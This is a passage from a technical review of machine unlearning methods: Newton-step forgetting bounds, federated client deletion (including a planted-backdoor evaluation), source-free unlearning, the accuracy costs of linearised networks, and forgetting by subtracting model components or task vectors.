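- **The settings in the appendix.** The main experiments used three passes on three data sets and four on the others. Adding the pass for g makes four or five, so the speed-up falls to between 10 and 12.5 times.
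- **Collecting requests.** Handling ten requests separately takes 40 to 50 passes, about as many as retraining once after all ten have arrived.
- **A faster way to retrain.** Since the loss has only one minimum, retraining could start from the current user weights instead of zero. Better solvers for quadratic problems could also shorten it.
- **Running time.** The comparison counts passes through the linearised model and gives no times. It therefore doesn't show the saving over retraining an ordinary network, whose passes require a different amount of work.

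Training the core weights takes much longer than any of this, but leaving it out is fair because neither forgetting nor retraining repeats it.

### The bound on remaining information

Each forgetting step is approximate, so Golatkar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the information about all the deleted data that remains in the weights:

[γ^τ c₀(c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + α)γ^τ].

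Here τ is the number of SGD steps per request, r is the fraction of the data that each request removes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of user weights is d, and the batch size is B. The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ are positive, and α is any positive number small enough to keep the denominator above zero. Finally,

γ = 1 − μ²/β²,

where β is the largest curvature of any single example's loss.

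Since γ is less than 1, more steps shrink the first part of the bound exponentially. They don't shrink c₂/(Bσ²), which comes from random variation between batches. Reducing it requires larger batches or more noise. Halving the fraction deleted per request cuts the term containing that fraction to a quarter. More noise reduces every term except the one with d, which represents the noise left over from earlier requests. This leftover noise grows with the number of weights, and later steps have to remove it.

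The bound does not depend on the number of requests, although the proof assumes that at least half the data remains. Each Newton step starts from the weights left by the previous request and moves them toward the correct minimum, so earlier errors shrink instead of building up. This is an important advantage over applying the kernel update repeatedly to an ordinary network.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything after two or three passes. Suppose β is 1 and μ is 0.0005, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Then γ differs from 1 by 0.00000025, and three passes reduce γ^τ by less than 0.1%. With ten million user weights, the term with d would fall below c₀ only after about 64 million steps, or more than 80,000 passes. A larger β would require even more steps.

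An intermediate result in the proof is more useful. Like the bound for the kernel method, it depends on the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, here divided by σ². In the published plots for Caltech-256 and FGVC Aircraft, the remaining information fell with more noise and more passes, with little further benefit after two or three passes. The best range for σ was 0.00001 to 0.001. (The update formula prints the noise as σ²ε, where ε has a standard deviation of 1, but the proof needs σε. For σ = 0.001, the printed version would add a thousandth of the intended noise.)

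### Deleting a client in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with separate clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client trains on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a server, which averages them. When a client asks for deletion, the server can't compute H for the retained data, because that data is on other machines.

*Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts Mixed-Linear Forgetting to federated learning. The method assumes that at least one trusted client will never ask for deletion, and treats it as the server. The clients train a linearised network together and send their final gradients. To delete a client, the server combines the other clients' gradients into g and estimates H from its own data, using the same Jacobian-vector products. It doesn't have to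 contact the clients again or store earlier models. On handwritten digits, using only the server's data cut the work per pass from 30.1 to 4.2 billion operations.

The Newton step requires every client's gradient at the final averaged weights, but in the printed training algorithm, each client sends its gradient at its own weights, before averaging. To correct this, the clients would have to compute one more gradient after the last round.

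In their main test, Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor through one client's data. They added a small patch to all of the client's images and labelled them as the first class, so the shared model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Unlearning the client should lower the backdoor's success rate to that of a model retrained without the client. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

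| Data | Accuracy: unlearned | Accuracy: retrained | Backdoor success: unlearned | Backdoor success: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.1 | 96.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Pictures of clothing | 86.4 | 86.6 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| DomainNet, 10 classes | 89.7 | 89.7 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 93.1 | 93.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Flowers, 5 classes | 95.3 | 97.1 | 6.0 | 12.5 |

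Only the first three rows test a linearised network. In the other rows, the clients trained just a final layer on frozen features from a large pre-trained model, so there was nothing to linearise. On digits, unlearning removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by six points. On clothing and CIFAR-10, further training on the retained clients' data brought the backdoor's success rate closer to the retrained model's (5.1% and 12.8%), but this requires those clients to take part. The low rate on flowers is not an advantage, because the aim is to match the retrained model.

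The theory assumes that all clients' data comes from the same distribution. When Jin and colleagues gave clients different mixtures of digits, accuracy after unlearning was 87–92%, compared with about 96% after retraining. The gap did not grow steadily as the mixtures became more different. On clothing images, the unlearned model stayed within about a point of the retrained one on both measures.

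"Certified" here refers to an upper bound on the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. The method adds no noise, so it doesn't meet the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning. One term of the bound is

4‖ΔG‖²/λ²_min,

where ΔG is the difference between the average JᵀJ on the retained clients' data and on the server's data, and λ_min is the smallest curvature on the server's data. On digits, the server's images provide fewer Jacobian rows than the network has weights, so λ_min equals the penalty μ. At μ = 0.01, which worked best there, the bound multiplies ‖ΔG‖² by 40,000.

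To test the estimate of H, Jin and colleagues measured the curvature along one fixed direction using progressively smaller samples. Using only 1% of the data changed the result by at most 0.4%. But the Newton step uses the inverse of H, which depends most on the directions with the least curvature, and measuring one direction gives little information about those. The experiments also don't cover requests from individuals. A membership attack was uninformative because the models did not overfit enough for it to work.

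### Forgetting without the retain data

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* considers a developer who no longer has the retained data at all. The method uses only the trained weights and the forget set. Like Guo and colleagues, it replaces the retained examples' total gradient with −∇_f, where ∇_f is the forget set's total gradient. The Newton step is then

w + H⁻¹∇_f,

and only H is missing.

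To estimate H, the method changes the trained weights by many random amounts δ. Each change would alter the retain loss by about

−∇_f · δ + ½δᵀHδ.

Measuring enough of these changes would determine H, but the retained data is gone, so the method measures the change in the forget set's loss instead. It then finds the matrix with no negative eigenvalues that best fits these measurements.

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* justifies the substitution by noting that both loss changes approach zero as δ shrinks. But the curvature estimate depends on how fast they shrink. If a model has one weight, and its loss has a curvature of 1 on the retain set and 3 on the forget set, then for δ = 0.1 curvature alone changes the two losses by 0.005 and 0.015. The difference is only 0.01, but using the forget-set change in place of the retain-set change makes the estimated curvature three times too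 high.

For the squared loss used in the experiments, the method estimates H_f, the forget set's matrix of second derivatives, if it uses enough random changes. Each random change δ alters the forget set's loss by ∇_f · δ + ½δᵀH_fδ, and the terms proportional to δ average out, so the best fit is H_f. A developer could compute H_f directly from the forget set, without random changes or fitting. Once adjusted for the sizes of the two sets, H_f is a reasonable substitute for H if the forget set is a large random sample, but it is likely to be a poor one if the forget set is a whole class or one person's unusual photographs. All the published tests delete random images.

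The published guarantee is also incomplete because it leaves out the error from using an estimate of H. It adapts a bound that Guo and colleagues proved for a Newton step with the true H. For a squared loss, the formula gives a remaining gradient of zero no matter how bad the estimate is.

The first tests used a linear classifier on features from ResNet-18. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 by the share of images deleted, in percent.

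| Share deleted | Test accuracy: source-free | Test accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: source-free | Forget accuracy: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 10 | 70 | 72 | 68 | 72 |
| 15 | 59 | 73 | 59 | 73 |

With 10% of the images deleted, test accuracy also rose with the number of random changes, from 57% with 250 to 70% with 500 and 72% with 1,000. A symmetric matrix for 512 features has 131,328 independent entries, so even 1,000 measurements are far too few to determine it. Still, four other methods that work without the retain data reached test accuracies of only 21% to 52%.

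Even with the true H, the Newton step did not always reproduce retraining. Its test accuracy was 49.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.0% for the retrained classifier, and 47.6% on Caltech-256, compared with 54.4%. For a squared loss, the step should have been exact. Early stopping or the added noise could explain the gap. If training stopped early, the gradients don't sum to zero, so ∇_f is not a correct substitute for the retained gradient. Mixed-Linear Forgetting avoids this problem by computing the gradient on the retain set, which requires access to that data.

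The method did better with Mixed-Linear networks, which linearised the last few layers of ResNet-18. After deleting 15% of the images, test accuracy was 84.5% on CIFAR-10 (86.3% for retraining), 61.4% on CIFAR-100 (63.1%) and 70.1% on Stanford Dogs (73.6%). It is unclear how the experiments handled H, since the last layers of ResNet-18 contain millions of weights and *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* calls storing and inverting such a large matrix impractical.

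A membership attack scored between 51% and 52% on the deleted images, where 50% is chance. The published tables don't include the attack's score before deletion, which might also have been close to chance.

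## How much accuracy a linearised network gives up

A linearised network may be less accurate than an ordinary one even before any deletion request. The loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to tens of percentage points, depending on the starting weights, the task and the amount of data. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are small by today's standards, so their exact figures are dated, but the reason for the loss applies to any linearised network.

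### Features that cannot change

Training a linearised network sets the weight on each entry of J(x) but leaves J(x) as it was at w₀. These entries are the model's features, just as a frozen network's outputs are the features for a new final layer. An ordinary network also changes its features as it trains.

Because its features are fixed, a linearised network can fail to fit data that the ordinary network fits exactly. The toy network sin(wx), with w₀ = 1, is an example. Its training examples are x = 1 and x = 2, with labels from the function sin(2x). The ordinary network fits both by moving w to 2, but the linearised one can only add a multiple of x·cos(x) to sin(x). Even with the best multiple, 1.45, its outputs are 1.62 and −0.29, while the labels are 0.91 and −0.76.

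Real networks usually have enough weights to fit their training data, so the loss of accuracy from linearising appears on new inputs. Fitting a label component of size b along a tangent-kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue μ moves the weights a squared distance of b²/μ. A component with μ = 0.01 therefore adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance as an equal one with μ = 1. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) uses a standard bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the distance moved. A linearised network should therefore do well when the labels lie mostly along the kernel's largest eigenvectors.

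Ordinary training rotates the kernel so that more of the labels fall along its top eigenvectors. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, the share of the labels along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors grew. The kernel's alignment with the function a network was learning also grew much more than its alignment with other functions.

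A developer could train an ordinary network until it has learned good features, then linearise it. Fort and colleagues recovered nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training this way. For unlearning, however, the first stage must use only data that will never have to be deleted.

### Gradients as features

In *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, Mu, Liang and Li (2020) tested how well pre-trained features work by linearising the top layer or block of a pre-trained network and training it with the same kind of modified forward pass as Mixed-Linear Forgetting. The table compares this with a linear classifier on the last-layer features and with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer or block. The CIFAR figures are accuracies in percent. The others are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

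| Pre-training | Target task | Last-layer features | Linearised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | CIFAR-10 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| Generating images | CIFAR-100 | 34.3 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Solving jigsaw puzzles | Objects in VOC07 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Solving jigsaw puzzles | Objects in COCO2014 | 42.1 | 45.6 | 52.7 |
| Classifying ImageNet | Objects in VOC07 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
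| Classifying ImageNet | Objects in COCO2014 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 63.4 |

Mu and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the pre-training resembles the target task. Pre-training on jigsaw puzzles teaches a network about shapes and positions but not directly about object categories, so the network has more left to learn during fine-tuning. After ImageNet pre-training, the linearised model scored higher than the ordinary network, which surprised them. An ordinary network can also make small changes, so its lower score probably reflects overfitting or poor settings.

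The gain over last-layer features came from pre-training, not from the extra weights. When the gradients came from a randomly initialised network, the model did no better than the last-layer classifier.

Fine-tuning only the top of a network is a fairly weak standard of comparison. On CIFAR-10, Mu and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between linearised and ordinary training grew from 1.3 points when they included one layer to 2.4 with two and 2.9 with three.

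### Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning

*LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers as Mixed-Linear Forgetting, tries to make a fully linearised network competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. Linearising a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, without other changes, gave a median test error over ten data sets that was 47% higher in relative terms than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Training only a new final layer gave an error 71% higher. The paper's method, Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning (LQF), makes three changes that together cut the excess to 12%.

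Replacing cross-entropy with squared error mattered most. A linearised network sums tens of millions of products to compute each output, and has no normalisation layer afterwards to keep that output in range. Large outputs saturate the cross-entropy loss, and then effectively only the last-layer features train. Squared error keeps pushing the outputs towards their targets, which were 15 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

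Preconditioning, which multiplies each gradient step by an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix, came second. In one example, the largest curvature of the loss was 1,482 times the smallest at the starting weights. Ordinary training moved the network to a region where the ratio was only 180, but a linearised network keeps its starting curvature, so plain gradient descent needs roughly eight times as many steps to train it. Because the curvature is constant, LQF has to compute the approximate inverse only once, using a method called K-FAC.

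Preconditioning with K-FAC doesn't change the minimum of a quadratic loss, so the improvement suggests that plain stochastic gradient descent had not reached it. Adam, which rescales each weight's steps separately, reached similar accuracy without K-FAC.

Switching to leaky ReLUs helped least on average. Achille and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50, then trained it on ImageNet for one more epoch.

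The table gives test errors in percent.

| Data | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Linearised, no changes | New final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Malaria cells | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
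| Oxford Flowers | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |

Results varied widely around the 12% median. On five of the ten data sets, LQF was no more than half a point worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Its error was more than twice as high on aircraft and nearly three times as high on cars. Telling similar aircraft or car models apart depends on details that matter little in ImageNet pre-training. On birds, aircraft and cars, LQF closed only about half the gap between training only a new final layer and ordinary fine-tuning.

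On the dog photographs the order reversed, and training only a new final layer gave the highest accuracy. These photographs come from ImageNet, so the frozen features probably separated the breeds already, and changing them only reduced accuracy.

Changing how the network pools its features can recover some of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50 normally averages its last feature map over all positions in the image. When Achille and colleagues passed the square root of the features' covariance matrix to the final layer instead, LQF's error fell from 27.1% to 16.3% on cars and from 34.5% to 29.2% on aircraft. On birds it fell to 17.1%, level with an ordinary network that used similar pooling.

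Two details of the comparison favour LQF. The main tests tried only two learning rates per method, but Achille and colleagues' search shows that the best rate for ordinary fine-tuning can vary by orders of magnitude between tasks, so better tuning might have widened the gap. LQF also beat ordinary fine-tuning on nearly every data set when there were only a few images per class, but the ordinary network used cross-entropy. In a separate test, squared error also improved ordinary fine-tuning on small data sets, so linearity may explain only part of LQF's advantage.

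### Linearising a random network

Without pre-training, the fixed features come from random weights. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of randomly initialised network on CIFAR-10. The kernel columns show results for the infinitely wide version of each network. "Improved" results use data augmentation and other refinements. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

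| Network | Ordinary | Linearised | Kernel | Ordinary, improved | Kernel, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48 | 43 | 58 | 67 | 62 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57 | 52 | 67 | 83 | 71 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80 | about 70 | 77 | 86 | 84 |

Fixed features explain only part of the linearised networks' errors. Averaging the outputs of 64 linearised fully connected networks, each with different random initial weights, raised accuracy from 43% to 58%, the same as the infinite kernel. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the randomness of those weights. Averaging 64 ordinary networks also gave 58%, so learning new features did not visibly improve accuracy for this architecture at a small learning rate.

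The benefit is clearer for the pooled network, where an average of ordinary networks reached 84%, seven points above the basic kernel. The linearised version did much worse than either, but this was due to slow optimisation. After more than ten million training steps, it still classified fewer than 90% of its own training images correctly. Pooling over the 1,024 positions in each image worsens the kernel's condition number by a factor of about 1,024.

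Common training techniques can further widen the accuracy gap between linearised and ordinary networks. Ordinary networks often benefit from learning rates at which a linearised network's training diverges. For the unpooled network, combining weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 points.

### How the gap grows with data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10. Test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of training images. They compared β for the network, its tangent kernel at random initialisation and the kernel of the infinitely wide network.

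| Model | β | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 49% | 10 times |
| Infinitely wide kernel | 0.213 | 61% | 26 times |
| Network's own tangent kernel | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times |

The last two columns follow from β. If the network and its own kernel had equal errors at some dataset size, the kernel's error would be about 32% higher than the network's after a tenfold increase in data and 75% higher after a hundredfold increase. The ordinary network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, batch size and learning rate within practical limits.

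Pre-training the kernel on a fixed amount of data didn't remove the difference. Vyas and colleagues took tangent kernels from networks already trained on 16,000 or 64,000 of the images. This training improved the kernels, but their error fell with more data at an exponent of only about 0.10, so ten times the data removed about a fifth of the error. These kernels start with a lower error, which makes them a good choice when data is scarce, but an ordinary network can catch up because its features keep improving as data arrives.

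Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern when they split CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes. Some networks clearly outperformed their linearised versions, but mostly on larger training sets. The size of the advantage depended on the architecture. With fewer training images, the weights stayed closer to w₀.

They also found that linearised networks generalised much better than ordinary ones when they labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of one of the starting kernel's eigenvectors. The ordinary networks rotated their kernels to fit the training labels quickly and overfitted. The labels were chosen to suit the kernel and mean nothing to a person, so the result shows that learning features can hurt generalisation, but not that it often does in practice.

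The artificial tasks that were harder for ordinary networks were also harder for linearised ones, even when the two kinds of network had very different accuracies. A linearised model can therefore help a developer rank tasks by difficulty, but its accuracy is a poor predictor of an ordinary network's accuracy.

### Language models

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on text in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model trained to fill in missing words. On each of 14 classification tasks, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with fitting a tangent-kernel classifier, which is equivalent to training the linearised model.

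Most of the tests used prompts. For example, to classify a film review, the researchers gave the model the review followed by "It was" and a blank, then compared its scores for "great" and "terrible". The table gives accuracy in percent with 16, 64 and 512 training examples per class, except for the paraphrase tests, which use F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall).

| Task | 16: fine-tuned | 16: kernel | 64: fine-tuned | 64: kernel | 512: fine-tuned | 512: kernel |
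|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 73.9 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 78.4 | 67.4 |
| Question types (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 97.2 | 88.2 |

Across all 14 tasks, the median gap was 1.5 points with 16 examples per class, 2.6 with 64 and 3.5 with 512. This increase is consistent with the image results, although 512 examples per class is still a small data set. On question types, however, the gap shrank from 24 points to 9.

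Prompts kept the gap small by making each task resemble the pre-training. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the prompt with a new final layer, the gap at 64 examples per class grew from 0.5 to 8 points on film reviews, and from 3 to 16 points on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. A prompt also has to suit the task. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt for classifying questions by type, which was little more than a colon, gave the model too little information.

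They also evaluated the tangent at the weights reached by ordinary fine-tuning, which is the approximation a developer relies on when linearising after training. On film reviews it was nearly as accurate as the real model, at 88.6% against 89.3%. On SNLI, another test of whether one sentence implies another, the real model reached 76.9% and the tangent only 56.9%. The classifiers trained with tangent kernels reached 64–67% on the same task. Training a linearised model at least fits the weights to its fixed features, whereas an approximation made afterwards uses weights that were fitted to different features.

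Malladi and colleagues report that fine-tuning was consistently kernel-like on eight of 14 tasks. Their threshold required the tangent-kernel approximation to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is too loose a match for unlearning.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, and the ordinary tangent kernel doesn't describe Adam's steps. For early training, Malladi and colleagues derived a replacement kernel that multiplies one example's gradient by the signs of the other's. This kernel isn't symmetric, so the least-squares formulas for deletion don't apply directly. But plain gradient descent came within four points of Adam on the prompted tasks, so a developer could avoid the problem by training without Adam.

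Low-rank adapters (LoRA) should make little difference to these results, because Malladi and colleagues prove that they barely change the kernel for plain gradient descent if the rank is high enough.

It is less certain that larger language models stay closer to their linearisations, though a theorem by Malladi and colleagues gives a reason to expect it. If a pre-trained model would solve the prompted task perfectly at infinite width, fine-tuning needs to change it less as it gets wider, and the linear approximation becomes accurate. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned only one size of model, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

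Greater width can also narrow the accuracy gap between the two models by making the ordinary one worse. Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network from random weights on 4,000 images and found that its accuracy rose with width at first, then fell towards that of the infinite-width kernel. In the language-model theorem, by contrast, the two models converge because pre-training has left little to learn.

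### What this means for choosing a linearised model

A linearised model is a reasonable choice when the pre-trained network already comes close to solving the task and there are at most a few hundred examples per class. But retraining on so little data takes little computation, so a developer gains less from avoiding it. Avoiding retraining saves the most computation on large data sets, where an ordinary network also benefits most from learning its own features. Linearised models are a poor choice for tasks far from the pre-training data, even when the data set is small, as the aircraft and car results show.

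Pre-training on data from the task itself can reduce the accuracy loss, as in the bird and aircraft experiments with Mixed-Linear Forgetting, provided that nobody will ask to delete that data. How much accuracy this recovers depends on how much such data the developer has.

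## Forgetting by subtracting a component of a linearised model

Linearising a network reduces its accuracy but allows a developer to make it forget data without solving any equations when a request arrives. The developer splits the training data into portions, trains a separate component on each portion from the same pre-trained weights, and combines the components by averaging their weights. To forget a portion, the developer removes its component from the average. This takes a few operations per weight, regardless of the number of training examples.

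Task negation also subtracts a weight change, the one learned from a task, but it aims to make the model worse at that task, and the result need not match any retrained model. Dropping a component gives the model that the same procedure would have produced without that portion of the data.

### When averaging weights averages outputs

Let τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ be the movements of three components away from w₀. A linearised network with weights w₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃ outputs

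f(x; w₀) + λ₁J(x)τ₁ + λ₂J(x)τ₂ + λ₃J(x)τ₃.

Each component adds its own change to the pre-trained output, and no term depends on two components at once. If the λs add up to 1, the output is the weighted average of the components' outputs.

For example, take a network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, both starting at 1. For an input of 1, the ordinary network outputs ab and the linearised one outputs a + b − 1. Suppose training on portions A, B and C leads to the weights in the first three rows.

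| Model | Weights | Linearised output | Ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (1, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (7, 1) | 7 | 7 |
| Average of all three | (4, 2) | 5 | 8 |
| Average of A and B | (2.5, 2.5) | 4 | 6.25 |

The linearised average outputs 5, the mean of 4, 4 and 7. To forget C, the developer multiplies the average weights by three, subtracts C's weights and divides by two. The output becomes 4, the mean for A and B. Subtracting only a third of C's weight change would also remove C, but it would leave the weights at (2, 2) and the output at 3, because A and B would each still have a weighting of one third.

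The ordinary average outputs 8, more than any of its components. Averaging only A and B still removes everything learned from C. But the components' outputs no longer determine the combined model's output, which may be inaccurate even when every component is accurate.

Exact forgetting therefore depends on training the components separately, and linearity makes the combined model predictable. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) applies the idea to ordinary networks and warns that some ways of combining the models make forgetting inexact. TIES-merging, a popular method, uses all the models to choose a common sign for each weight, so subtracting one model afterwards does not undo its effect on those choices.

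Even in a linearised network, averaging components trained on separate parts of the data can give a less accurate model than training on all the data together. In the two-weight example from the derivation of the one-step update, training on the retained example alone gives weights (1, 0), and training on the other example alone gives (1.5, 1.5). Their average, (1.25, 0.75), outputs 1.25 and 2 for labels of 1 and 3, whereas joint training fits both labels exactly. Forgetting is still exact, because dropping the second component leaves the retrained weights, (1, 0).

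### Tangent Transformers

In *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) tested this approach on ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. They first had to extend Mixed-Linear Forgetting's modified forward pass to attention.

For each image patch, attention computes a weighted average of the patches' value vectors. Let φⱼ be the weight on patch j and vⱼ its value. Moving along the user weights changes the score behind each φⱼ at a rate ψⱼ and each value at a rate γⱼ. The attention output then changes at the rate

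Σ φⱼ(ψⱼ − ψ̄)vⱼ + Σ φⱼγⱼ,

where ψ̄ is the average of the ψⱼ, weighted by φⱼ. The first sum comes from shifting attention between patches, and the second from the changing values. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2 and 6, so the output is 3. If the first score rises at a rate of 0.4, attention moves towards the smaller value and the output falls at a rate of 0.3. If both values also rise at a rate of 0.4, the net change is +0.1. All these quantities are available during one forward pass.

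(The printed rule for GeLU, the usual activation function in transformers, contains an error. The slope at x should be the normal distribution's cumulative probability plus x times its density, but the formula uses the cumulative probability in both places. At x = 1 this gives 1.68 instead of 1.08.)

Processing one image at a time, the linearised transformer took 0.204 seconds per training example, compared with 0.147 for the ordinary one, and 0.065 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.021. Most of the experiments linearised only the last attention block, which reduces the extra computation.

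The table gives test accuracy in percent for four of the seven data sets and the average over all seven. Training updated the last attention block and the final layer in both the ordinary and linearised models.

| Data | Ordinary: all data | Ordinary: 10 portions | Ordinary: 50 portions | Linearised: all data | Linearised: 10 portions | Linearised: 25 portions | Linearised: 50 portions | Final layer only: all data |
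|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 88.8 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 69.9 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 62.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 67.3 | 19.8 | 8.4 | 67.2 | 58.4 | 49.2 | 41.5 | 57.4 |
| Average of seven | 85.0 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 84.3 | 81.3 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 81.6 |

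With all the data in one portion, the linearised model was on average only 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary network. The linearised model had some advantage in this comparison, because Liu and colleagues also tried resetting its last block before linearising and kept whichever version worked better. Fine-tuning seven blocks instead of one raised the ordinary network's accuracy on aircraft to 77.7%, while the linearised network reached 60.5%.

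When the data was split into 50 portions, the linearised model lost 8.6 points on average and the ordinary one lost 22.8. Nearly all of the linearised model's advantage came from the data sets of birds, aircraft and cars. On the four data sets closest to ImageNet, the averages of ten ordinary networks were within half a point of the linearised ones, probably because fine-tuning had changed the networks so little.

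The last column gives a stricter comparison, with a new final layer trained on all the data. This layer was slightly more accurate on average than the linearised model with ten portions, and almost six points more accurate than the one with 50. A developer can delete individual images from it with a Newton step, without splitting the data. On these tasks, a developer would therefore have reason to accept the lower accuracy of components mainly when they need very simple deletion or want to train the portions in parallel.

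### Dropping portions after a request

Liu and colleagues could drop 25 of a model's 50 components with a loss of only 4.0% in accuracy. They also compared their linearised model with SISA, an earlier method that trains separate models on separate portions of the data and combines their predictions. The linearised model was more accurate for every data set and number of dropped portions, by 11.0% on average.

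Half of the components may be dropped after relatively few requests. A request to delete one image removes the whole portion containing it, which is 2% of the data, even though the request concerns only that image. If requests arrive at random, about 34 are enough to affect half of the 50 portions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simply dropping components does not scale to many requests.

The alternative is to retrain the affected component on what remains of its portion. This takes about a fiftieth of a full training run and still guarantees exact forgetting, but the time now depends on the size of the portion. Deleting half of the data this way lowered accuracy by 6.2%, more than dropping 25 whole portions did, probably because 25 components trained on full portions are better than 50 trained on half the data in each. The fiftyfold saving applies only to requests that affect a single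 portion. Deleting a random half of the data at once would mean retraining every component.

The developer must store each component's weights in order to subtract them later. The last block of ViT-L/16 has about 12.6 million weights, so 50 components take up roughly 2.5 GB. Smaller portions of the data also contain fewer examples of rare classes, and Liu and colleagues note that splitting reduces accuracy on these classes when the data is highly imbalanced.

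### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the weight change τ from fine-tuning on a task its task vector. Adding the vector to the pre-trained weights makes the model better at the task. For task negation, they set the weights to

w₀ − λτ

and choose λ on held-out data. They tested this on vision transformers from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It can classify images for a new task without fine-tuning by comparing them with the names of the classes. The eight target tasks included recognising cars, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images, with ImageNet as a control task whose accuracy should stay high.

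On ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three networks, negation lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 48.3% to 24.0%, and ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 60.9%. A random vector of the same size in each layer lowered target accuracy only to 45.7%. Maximising the loss on the target task lowered target accuracy to 2.7%, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.25%. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

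These results are useful for suppressing a behaviour, but they are not evidence that the resulting model matches a retrained one. If a developer fine-tunes CLIP on photographs of cars and then has to make it forget all of them, the retrained model is the pre-trained one, whose weights the developer already has. That model scores 48.3% on average, and negation deliberately pushes the score lower.

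### Negation in the tangent space

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) repeated the test with linearised networks in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They linearised CLIP's image encoder at its pre-trained weights, trained the linearised version on each task, and subtracted the resulting task vector. They also took task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and subtracted them in the linearised network. For each method, they chose the size of the step that gave the lowest target accuracy while keeping at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The table gives average target accuracy in percent, so lower values mean more forgetting.

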